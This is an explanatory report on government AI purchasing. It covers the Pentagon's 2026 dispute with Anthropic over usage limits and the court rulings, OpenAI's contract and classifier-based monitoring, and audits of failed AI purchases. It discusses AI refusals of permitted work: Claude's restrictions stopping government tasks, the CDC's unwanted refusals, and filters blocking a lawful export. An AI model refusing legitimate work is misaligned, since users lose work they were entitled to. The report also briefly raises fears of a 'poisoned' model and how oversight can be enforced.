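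Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed some things that its commercial policy did not, including offensive cyber operations. The military policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system chooses and attacks a target without a human decision. In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its three million staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

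| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". He threatens to label it a supply chain risk, or to force it to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act. |
| 26 February | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refuses. |
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth bars military contractors from any business with the company. OpenAI announces its own Pentagon deal hours later. |
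| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. |
| 9 March | Anthropic challenges the designations in two courts. |
| 26 March | A district judge in California temporarily blocks Trump's and Hegseth's orders and one designation. |
| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refuses to suspend the other designation. |
| 27 August | The district judge sets aside the first designation. |
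| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit upholds the second by two votes to one. |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit. |

Hegseth's two threats on 24 February were hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, also wrote the memo justifying the designation. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here".

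The penalties went far beyond losing the prototype deal. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Civilian agencies began dropping Claude within hours of Trump's order, and GSA removed it from USAi. By late November GSA was again offering agencies Claude at a discount, but the Pentagon's exclusion remained in force.

### Why the two courts ruled differently

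Hegseth's first designation used section 3252 of title 10, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. District Judge Rita Lin read this as a law about covert acts, such as planting malicious code. Under that reading, it does not cover a company that openly insists on a contract term.

Lin also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael's risk assessment relied partly on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The procedure was also faulty because Hegseth never explained what less intrusive measures he had considered, and Pentagon rules required the under secretary for intelligence, rather than Michael, to write the risk assessment. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin left the Pentagon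 free to choose another AI vendor.

The second designation used section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security. The section covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to deny or disrupt its function. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to passages in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term rather than for its views on AI regulation.

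Judge Karen Henderson dissented, concluding that Congress used "manipulate" to mean deceptive acts because it appears beside words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own wording indicates different threats. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

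The courts also emphasised different facts about Claude. Lin found that the two disputed restrictions existed only as written terms. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. During the case, the government stopped arguing that Anthropic might shut Claude down mid-operation and argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned". Lin saw no reason to suspect this, and noted that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new model before using it. The D.C. Circuit majority considered Anthropic's influence over each new version enough, because the Pentagon cannot keep using models "trapped in amber".

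Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests and regularly replaces them, so the majority's reasoning could apply to almost any of these developers. But the statute requires an agency head to find that excluding the vendor is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The head of a benefits agency would struggle to show this. In the Pentagon's case, the majority accepted that checking every contractor's use of Claude would take too long, which suggests that the second requirement may not restrain the Pentagon much.

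The case was still open in mid-November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to rehear the case, because that court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

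### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" and addressed the same two concerns differently. It has published only parts of its agreement, which Tillipman analysed in March. These parts define the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons by referring to existing laws and Pentagon policies. OpenAI says the contract locks in those laws and policies "as they exist today", but outsiders cannot check how that works without the full text.

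After a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced amendments on 2 March. One amendment bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons or nationals, consistent with applicable laws. OpenAI also said that Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

The word "intentionally" leaves a lot of room for incidental surveillance of Americans. Suppose analysts lawfully buy phone location records to study a foreign port and ask the model to trace everyone who has been there. The results include the home addresses of 1,000 Americans. The Pentagon could say it never set out to watch Americans, and the published terms would give OpenAI little basis to disagree.

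OpenAI relies more on technology than on wording. It says its models run only in the cloud, behind a "safety stack" that it operates itself. The stack includes classifiers (programs that look for forbidden uses) and staff with security clearances who can monitor use. Cloud-only deployment should rule out a drone that has to work without a connection, but not a system that picks targets in a data centre and sends them to a weapon.

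### Who can stop a forbidden use in time

| Limit | Who interprets it first | Who could stop a breach as it happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's two contractual bans | Anthropic and the Pentagon, who may disagree | Only the Pentagon, since Anthropic cannot see or interrupt the use |
| Refusals trained into a model | The developer, before delivery | Nobody needs to act if the refusal works, but training is imperfect |
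| OpenAI's references to existing law | The Pentagon | The Pentagon |
| OpenAI's safety stack | OpenAI | OpenAI, if the agreement lets it block a lawful use |
| Statutes and the Constitution | Government lawyers, then the courts | Usually nobody outside the government, because a lawsuit comes later |

Anthropic's restrictions were worded more firmly, but it had no technical way to enforce them. OpenAI accepted weaker wording and kept some technical control. A cloud service that OpenAI monitors looks easier to interrupt than a copy of Claude that Anthropic cannot reach, so the Pentagon's fear that a vendor might disable a model during an operation seems to apply more to OpenAI.

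OpenAI may have less control than it appears to. Tillipman asks which term would prevail if the safety stack blocked a use that "any lawful use" permits. Hegseth's memo suggests that the Pentagon would expect the use to be allowed. Altman told OpenAI's staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions".

Contract law is too slow to give vendors much help in enforcing their restrictions. Under an ordinary FAR contract, a vendor that thinks the government has broken a restriction generally has to keep working and seek compensation later. An other transaction agreement provides only the dispute process that the parties wrote into it. Terminating the agreement would not undo a use that had already happened, and the vendor might not be able to withdraw its model. In March the Washington Post reported that the administration would use government powers to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

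A vendor also cannot object to a use of its model that it never learns about. The Pentagon could let an inspector with a security clearance read the model's logs, and require the inspector to report breaches to Congress. The inspector would come from outside the command that uses the model. Officials would still make the military decisions, but they would find it harder to break a restriction unnoticed.

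### Whether vendors should set military limits

The best argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a government that misuses force but cannot remove a software company's board. The armed forces also buy from many vendors, and a commander cannot study each one's usage policy before an operation. Troops under fire cannot wait for a vendor's permission, yet according to Michael, Anthropic said in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions.

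Thayer argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical tool. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas also worried about models "shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did encounter unwanted refusals in 2025, and found that Claude was refusing some of its prompts because the agency was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem.

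Vendors can reply that they know where their products fail. An aircraft maker can set a maximum safe speed without taking command of the air force. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

On surveillance, he argued that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". A government might lawfully hold a million people's movements, purchases and public posts but lack the staff to combine them. A model could cheaply build a profile of each person from these records. Because Congress wrote the existing laws when such work was impractical, this could be legal, and a contract term allowing "any lawful use" would not prevent it.

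A Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's two restrictions would have barely limited what the Pentagon wanted to do. The Pentagon's refusal to accept them makes more sense as an attempt to avoid setting a precedent, since accepting one company's limits would invite others to add their own.

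The restrictions on autonomous use and domestic surveillance seem to call for different solutions. Reliability is partly a technical question, so a contract could ban autonomous use until the system passes tests agreed in advance. No test can determine how much surveillance of its own citizens a democracy should allow. The Pentagon's argument is a much stronger reason to buy from another vendor than to punish one that refuses.

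### Regulation by contract

Tillipman thinks Congress and the courts should settle these questions, not contracts. She calls the current approach "regulation by contract" because agreements between the government and individual companies increasingly set the rules for military AI. Those agreements bind only the parties that sign them and involve no public deliberation. OpenAI's surveillance terms changed within days because of public anger, and the public learned of the change from a social media post.

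Competition strengthens her argument. Altman told staff that at least one rival, presumably xAI, would in effect offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. If the Pentagon prefers vendors with fewer restrictions, a company that keeps its limits can lose the work without preventing the use it objects to. A statute would apply to the military no matter which model it bought.

Still, a contract limit may be the only specific protection available until Congress acts. Contracts also work well for things a buyer can test, such as how often a targeting system misidentifies a vehicle. Tillipman's case is strongest on surveillance and lethal force, where the people most affected have no part in the negotiation.

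### The term in civilian contracts

GSA tried to bring a similar rule to civilian agencies. Its first draft AI clause, published a week after Trump's order, would have given the government a licence to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose". It would also have prohibited systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

That wording could have caused trouble even in a benefits office. Suppose the assistant blocks a caseworker's request to export 10,000 claimants' files because its filters treat bulk exports as a likely attack. If the agency had a lawful reason for the export, this useful safeguard could have put the vendor in breach.

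GSA dropped the licence in June, and it appears to be absent from the final clause as well. The final text also requires vendors to report changes that materially weaken a model's guardrails, which would make little sense if GSA wanted those guardrails gone. The clause still overrides a vendor's usage policy where the two conflict, but without a general right to any lawful use, fewer of the vendor's limits should conflict with it. For example, a vendor's ban on using the assistant to decide claims without a human probably survives.

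The benefits agency should therefore read the usage policy, which federal buyers of language models must request anyway, before it signs. It should also test for unwanted refusals by asking the assistant to summarise ordinary files that mention domestic violence, drug use or suicide. If it refuses, the agency can ask the vendor to adjust that behaviour for caseworkers and leave the other safeguards in place, much as Anthropic did for the CDC.

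## What failed purchases and official audits show

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic reached the courts because each side had put its demands in writing and neither gave way. Most troubled AI purchases fail for more ordinary reasons, such as a product that cannot read the buyer's records or a supplier that runs out of money. In some of these cases, auditors and reporters have published enough to show which safeguard was missing. Readers can then ask whether procurement rules blocked the safeguard, officials skipped it, or the problem arose outside the purchase.

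### MD Anderson's cancer adviser

In 2012 the MD Anderson Cancer Center, a public University of Texas hospital in Houston, hired IBM to build an "Oncology Expert Advisor" on IBM's Watson software. The system was meant to read patient records and medical research, then help doctors elsewhere match the care at MD Anderson. The project cost more than $62.1 million, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*. By September 2016 the hospital had paid about $39 million to IBM and nearly $23 million to the consultancy PwC, Ars Technica reports, but no doctor was using the system to treat patients.

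MD Anderson spent most of this money without a competition. University auditors reviewed six non-competitive purchases worth $51.4 million and found that nobody had formally justified and approved two of them as exceptions, according to the trade magazine CIO. The hospital extended IBM's contract 12 times while the project grew from one type of leukaemia to six, and then to lung cancer. Some fees were just below the threshold for approval by the university's governing board. The project's leader, Lynda Chin, also kept it out of the hospital's usual IT review, arguing that it was research.

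The project stalled because MD Anderson moved to a new medical records system in 2016 and nobody updated the adviser to work with it, a problem an IT review might have caught. Medical staff told the auditors that the lung cancer version had reached nearly 90% accuracy in an internal pilot, but that they could not resume testing until someone connected it to the new records and updated its drug and trial data. IBM ended its support that September and agreed with the university that the system was "not ready for human investigational or clinical use".

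Chin disputed the findings and argued that the IT department had tacitly accepted her decision by never asking her to follow its policies. The university's chancellor, William McRaven, acknowledged that the hospital had paid contractors whether or not they completed the original work. He said that research goals had shifted, often making the original contracts moot, and that the records were too incomplete to determine whether contractors had met the revised milestones. A hospital can write down each new milestone before it pays for the next stage, even when research goals shift.

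The auditors looked only at contracting and did not judge whether the software worked, so the case is good evidence of bad purchasing but weak evidence of how well Watson worked. Xconomy's *UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project* reports that the university later invited bids from new partners and that IBM was free to compete.

### The Los Angeles school chatbot

The Los Angeles Unified School District held a competition for "Ed", a chatbot meant to help students with tasks from checking cafeteria menus to catching up on schoolwork. According to LAist, the district considered three companies and said that no ready-made product did what it wanted. Government Technology reports that a panel would have scored the bids under the district's rules. A start-up called AllHere won. Its two-year, $6.2 million contract began in July 2023 and had three optional one-year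 extensions, according to LA School Report.

The district unveiled the chatbot Ed in March 2024. Fortune (2026) reports that about three months later, after paying AllHere $3 million, the district ended its dealings with the company, which went bankrupt. A former AllHere employee told the district's investigators about the company's data security, and the investigators looked into whether Ed had put students' personal information at risk.

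The contract already covered student data, and the superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that it contained specific language that would have ruled out some of the alleged shortcuts. But such a ban does little unless the buyer checks compliance, and the district seems to have learned of the problem from someone AllHere had laid off. It is unclear how thoroughly the district tested Ed before the launch. An independent security test before any student records entered the system would have been an obvious way to check compliance.

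The district also had a financial interest in Ed's success, which gave it less reason to look for faults. The district and AllHere planned to market the chatbot to other school systems and share the profits and licence fees.

Some of the trouble may have had causes outside the procurement process. In November 2024, US authorities arrested AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, and charged her with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. She has pleaded not guilty, according to Education Week (2026). If the company misled its investors, it could also have misled an honest evaluation panel.

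The selection of AllHere is also in question. In *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal*, Keierleber and Moore (2026) report that months before the school board approved the contract, district leaders received an invitation to meet AllHere's chief executive and a consultant. Such a meeting can be ordinary market research, or it can give one bidder an unfair advantage. The FBI searched Superintendent Carvalho's home and office in February 2026, and he resigned in June. He denies wrongdoing and says he had no role in choosing AllHere. Prosecutors had not charged him when he resigned, according to KLVI AM 560's *Carvalho Resigns As L.A. Schools Superintendent* (2026).

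Whatever the investigation finds, a buyer can limit this kind of loss by checking a start-up's finances before awarding the contract and paying only for parts of the product that have passed a test.

### Thirteen federal purchases

GAO's 2026 report on AI purchases covers less dramatic problems. Between October 2024 and April 2026, GAO studied 13 purchases in depth: four each at the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security, three at Veterans Affairs (VA) and two at GSA. It chose purchases that covered different kinds of AI, contract types and stages of purchase. It read 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed the officials involved as well as senior buyers at those agencies and the Commerce Department. GAO warns that findings from this sample cannot be generalised to other purchases. Much of the evidence is the officials'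 own account of what went wrong.

Four of the purchases ran into trouble that bears on safety or testing.

| Purchase | Terms or route | Problem | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VA software that looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey answers | New contract with one vendor | Too little improvement over existing tools to justify the extra cost | VA retired it in January 2023, before it entered production |
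| Damage assessment from aerial images, for the disaster agency FEMA | Contract without certain data rights | The model struggled to tell types of dwelling apart, and FEMA could not share its results with state partners | FEMA continued it for 12 months, and had retired it by February 2026 |
| Generative AI that helped write FEMA's disaster plans | Order under an existing GSA contract | FEMA could not require the vendor to test it after the award | FEMA had retired it by February 2026 |
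| Early work on Maven, which finds possible military targets in images for people to assess | Funding without well-defined requirements | Officials could not hold vendors to weekly deliverables | Officials are adding performance requirements to later contracts |

VA seems to have been right to stop before relying on the suicide-risk software, which added too little. The mistake was that its staff did not then write down what they had learned, even though VA had several other AI purchases related to suicide prevention.

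FEMA officials told the vendor about the trouble with dwellings but kept no record of doing so. They also expected the model to make more errors in regions that looked different from its training images. FEMA staff using the same contract after a disaster elsewhere could therefore have trusted the model's damage estimates without knowing about either weakness.

The analysts grouped the difficulties officials described into six areas: finding experts, securing rights over data and intellectual property, slow procedures, defining requirements and contract terms, testing, and cost. They confirmed that all five agencies faced difficulties in every area. The shortage of experts makes several of the others worse. For example, officials buying AI to help assess veterans' benefit claims told GAO that they struggled to write effective evaluation factors because they lacked technical expertise.

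GAO recommended that the four agencies collect lessons systematically because none of their policies required it, although M-25-22 calls for agencies to share what they know through a GSA repository. All four agreed, and Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026. Other FEMA offices would have learned of the damage model's problems from a shared record, but the record would not have given FEMA the right to demand tests of the planning tool. Officials may also hesitate to record the faults of a product they have just renewed.

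### How a missing label removes safety duties

Federal agencies must apply OMB's minimum safeguards only to uses they classify as high-impact, so a misclassified tool can go into use without those safeguards. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) describes how this can happen. VA, which runs hospitals for former service members, offers its staff two general chat tools, its own VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, for work that may involve patient information. Clinicians paste in information about a patient, and the tool drafts a note or summarises the patient's care.

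VA did not label either tool high-impact, though it gave that label to Ambient AI Scribe, a pilot tool that listens to a patient's visit and drafts the medical note.

| | Ambient AI Scribe | VA GPT and Copilot Chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical use | Drafts notes from what it hears during a visit | Draft notes and summaries from text that clinicians supply |
| VA's classification | High-impact | Not high-impact |
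| Testing and impact assessment before use | Required | Not triggered |
| Monitoring for harm | Required | Not triggered |
| Human oversight | Required | Left to the user |

Inspectors found 135 prompts in an internal app where staff share instructions for the chat tools. Of these, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarising. Staff chose which prompts to upload, so the count does not measure how often clinicians use the tools, and VA has no way to measure that. The prompts do show that some staff were using general chat tools for much the same job as the Scribe.

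VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, whereas a chat tool writes new text. A clinician can open a search result and see who wrote it, but an invented symptom in a draft note looks the same as a real one.

The inspectors cited a 2025 study by Elham Asgari and colleagues, which found invented content in 1.5% of sentences in AI-written clinical notes. Of those errors, 44% were serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. That is about one serious invention in every 150 sentences, or about 200 in 1,000 notes of 30 sentences each, before review. VA's own rate could be higher or lower, because errors depend heavily on the prompt and nobody at VA tests the prompts centrally.

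The VA Office of Inspector General did not document harm to any patient. Its inspectors searched a safety reporting system that receives about 180,000 submissions a year and found no mention of AI. This is limited evidence that no harm occurred, because the system had no category for AI and VA could not tell afterwards which records a chat tool had helped to write. A wrong classification can go uncorrected, because without the label the agency does not have to do the monitoring that might show the label was needed.

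M-25-21 also tells agencies to remove needless bureaucracy, which gave VA's leaders a reason for their approach. One leader understood the guidance as being to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". Requiring an impact assessment before somebody uses a chatbot to tidy up an email would be wasteful. The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts, and reasoned that this was not high-impact because AI was not the principal basis for their decisions. Since the high-impact label depends on the use, VA could have applied the safeguards to clinical notes without applying them to emails.

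The inspector general first warned VA in January 2026. VA then brought its patient safety staff into its AI governance and began working to add AI to the reporting system. It agreed in principle to define which clinical uses are allowed. It fully agreed to consider applying the Scribe's safeguards to the chat tools and to monitor AI risks in its safety programmes. The target date for all three commitments is April 2027, 15 months after the first warning.

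A wrong classification also weakens the purchase, because bidders will not learn from the solicitation that they must support the safeguards. If the agency corrects the classification later, it has to negotiate for that support with a vendor that did not include it in its price.

### Unclassified tools at the Agriculture Department

Inspectors at the Department of Agriculture (USDA) picked eight AI uses whose descriptions suggested a high impact and asked for the records showing how officials had classified them. The department's IT office had not carried out or documented the required reviews, according to the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026). Some of the eight might turn out not to be high-impact, but until someone classifies them, any that are will escape the safeguards, as they would if they had been misclassified.

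The inspectors also checked whether a senior official had formally authorised each system to operate, a step that at USDA includes accepting the system's security risks. Of the 82 AI uses in the department's 2024 inventory, 73 had gone into operation without that authorisation. Two of the other nine lacked required documents. The inspectors concluded that USDA had prioritised adopting AI over security and governance. They warned of possible data breaches but reported none.

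Even the figure of 82 is uncertain, because USDA compiled its inventory by asking staff once a year to report their own AI. A team that did not realise its software contained AI would not have reported it. USDA had appointed a chief AI officer and published a strategy on time, but it had not updated its internal policies, written a policy for generative AI or put the minimum safeguards in place for high-impact uses.

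USDA agreed with all four recommendations. It set a deadline of 30 June 2026 for an AI checklist that every IT purchase would go through. The checklist would confirm that the use is in the inventory and that someone has determined its impact, and the chief AI officer or a delegate could refuse approval. By the end of that year, USDA also planned to have a process for reviewing authorised systems when AI is added to them, such as a new assistant in an old word processor. Neither step would necessarily catch a free tool that an employee opens in a browser.

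### Whether the rules or the officials were at fault

| Case | Missing safeguard | Could officials have used it? | Most likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MD Anderson | IT review, and payment tied to finished work | Yes | Officials bypassed normal controls |
| Los Angeles schools | An effective check on the supplier and its handling of data | Probably | Unsettled, with alleged fraud outside the purchase |
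| FEMA planning tool | Tests by the vendor after the award | Not under the existing contract | A fast buying route with fixed terms |
| FEMA damage assessment | Data rights and a record of known errors | Yes | Officials did not secure or record them |
| Early Maven contracts | Defined performance requirements | Yes | Pressure to get the technology quickly |
| VA chat tools | Testing and monitoring of clinical use | Yes | A doubtful classification |
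| USDA's AI uses | Impact reviews and security authorisation | Yes, and policy required them | Adoption came before controls |

Only the FEMA planning tool case clearly supports the complaint that procurement rules stop officials from demanding safety. Even there, FEMA could in principle have awarded a new contract with its own terms, but it would have missed its deadlines. In most of the other cases, officials had the power to demand safety and did not use it.

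This count probably makes the rules look better than they are. Auditors and inspectors general usually compare what officials did with what the rules required, so they are far more likely to find violations than flaws in the rules themselves. GAO's interviews may have the opposite bias, because officials have an interest in blaming slow procedures for their own mistakes. Yet even by the officials' own accounts, the Maven contracts lacked requirements that later contracts could include, and FEMA did not obtain data rights it turned out to need.

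The rules can also do harm indirectly. If a careful purchase takes two years, an official with an urgent need will choose an existing contract, an informal arrangement or a tool the agency already has, and each of these may come with fewer safeguards. Adding testing rights to these faster routes would help more than telling the official to follow the rules more closely, which does not solve the problem. GSA's new AI clause partly does this by letting the government run its own automated assessments, but it would not require vendors to run the tests that FEMA wanted.

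Agencies can sometimes buy both quickly and carefully. Maven's officials later gave relatively small contracts to several vendors and tested their products before committing to larger ones. The Army rejected targeting software for its combat vehicles that would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million annually. Refusing was still easy because the Army did not yet depend on the product.

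### What known failures cannot show

These cases don't show how often AI purchases fail. Reporters write about a bankrupt start-up or an FBI search, and auditors tend to look where they suspect trouble. A town whose chatbot has answered questions about rubbish collection for three years without incident will probably never appear in a news story or an audit. Seven bad cases could come from 20 purchases or 20,000, and nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing the total.

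Failures that nobody noticed are also missing from the published cases. VA could not trace AI-written records, and USDA could not be sure which AI systems it had, so neither could have counted its failures accurately. If an AI assistant leaves a missed deadline out of one summary in 50, some claimants may lose their benefits without anyone connecting the losses. It is therefore hard to tell even whether the published cases make government AI look more or less dangerous than it is.

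The older systems also differ from the general-purpose language models that agencies buy now. IBM's adviser, FEMA's image model and VA's suicide-risk software each had a fairly narrow job, so a buyer could decide in advance what a correct answer looked like. An employee can give a chat tool a new job by writing a new prompt, as VA's clinicians did, and a test run at the time of purchase will not cover that job. Lessons from the older cases about payments, records and supplier checks apply quite well to language models, but the accuracy figures and particular faults of the older systems apply much less.

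At present, researchers can mostly study AI purchases that went wrong in public. Better evidence would have to include the uneventful ones. If agencies sent GSA's repository a short record of every AI contract, with the tests they ran, the faults they found and whether they renewed the contract, researchers could compare similar purchases with and without a given safeguard.
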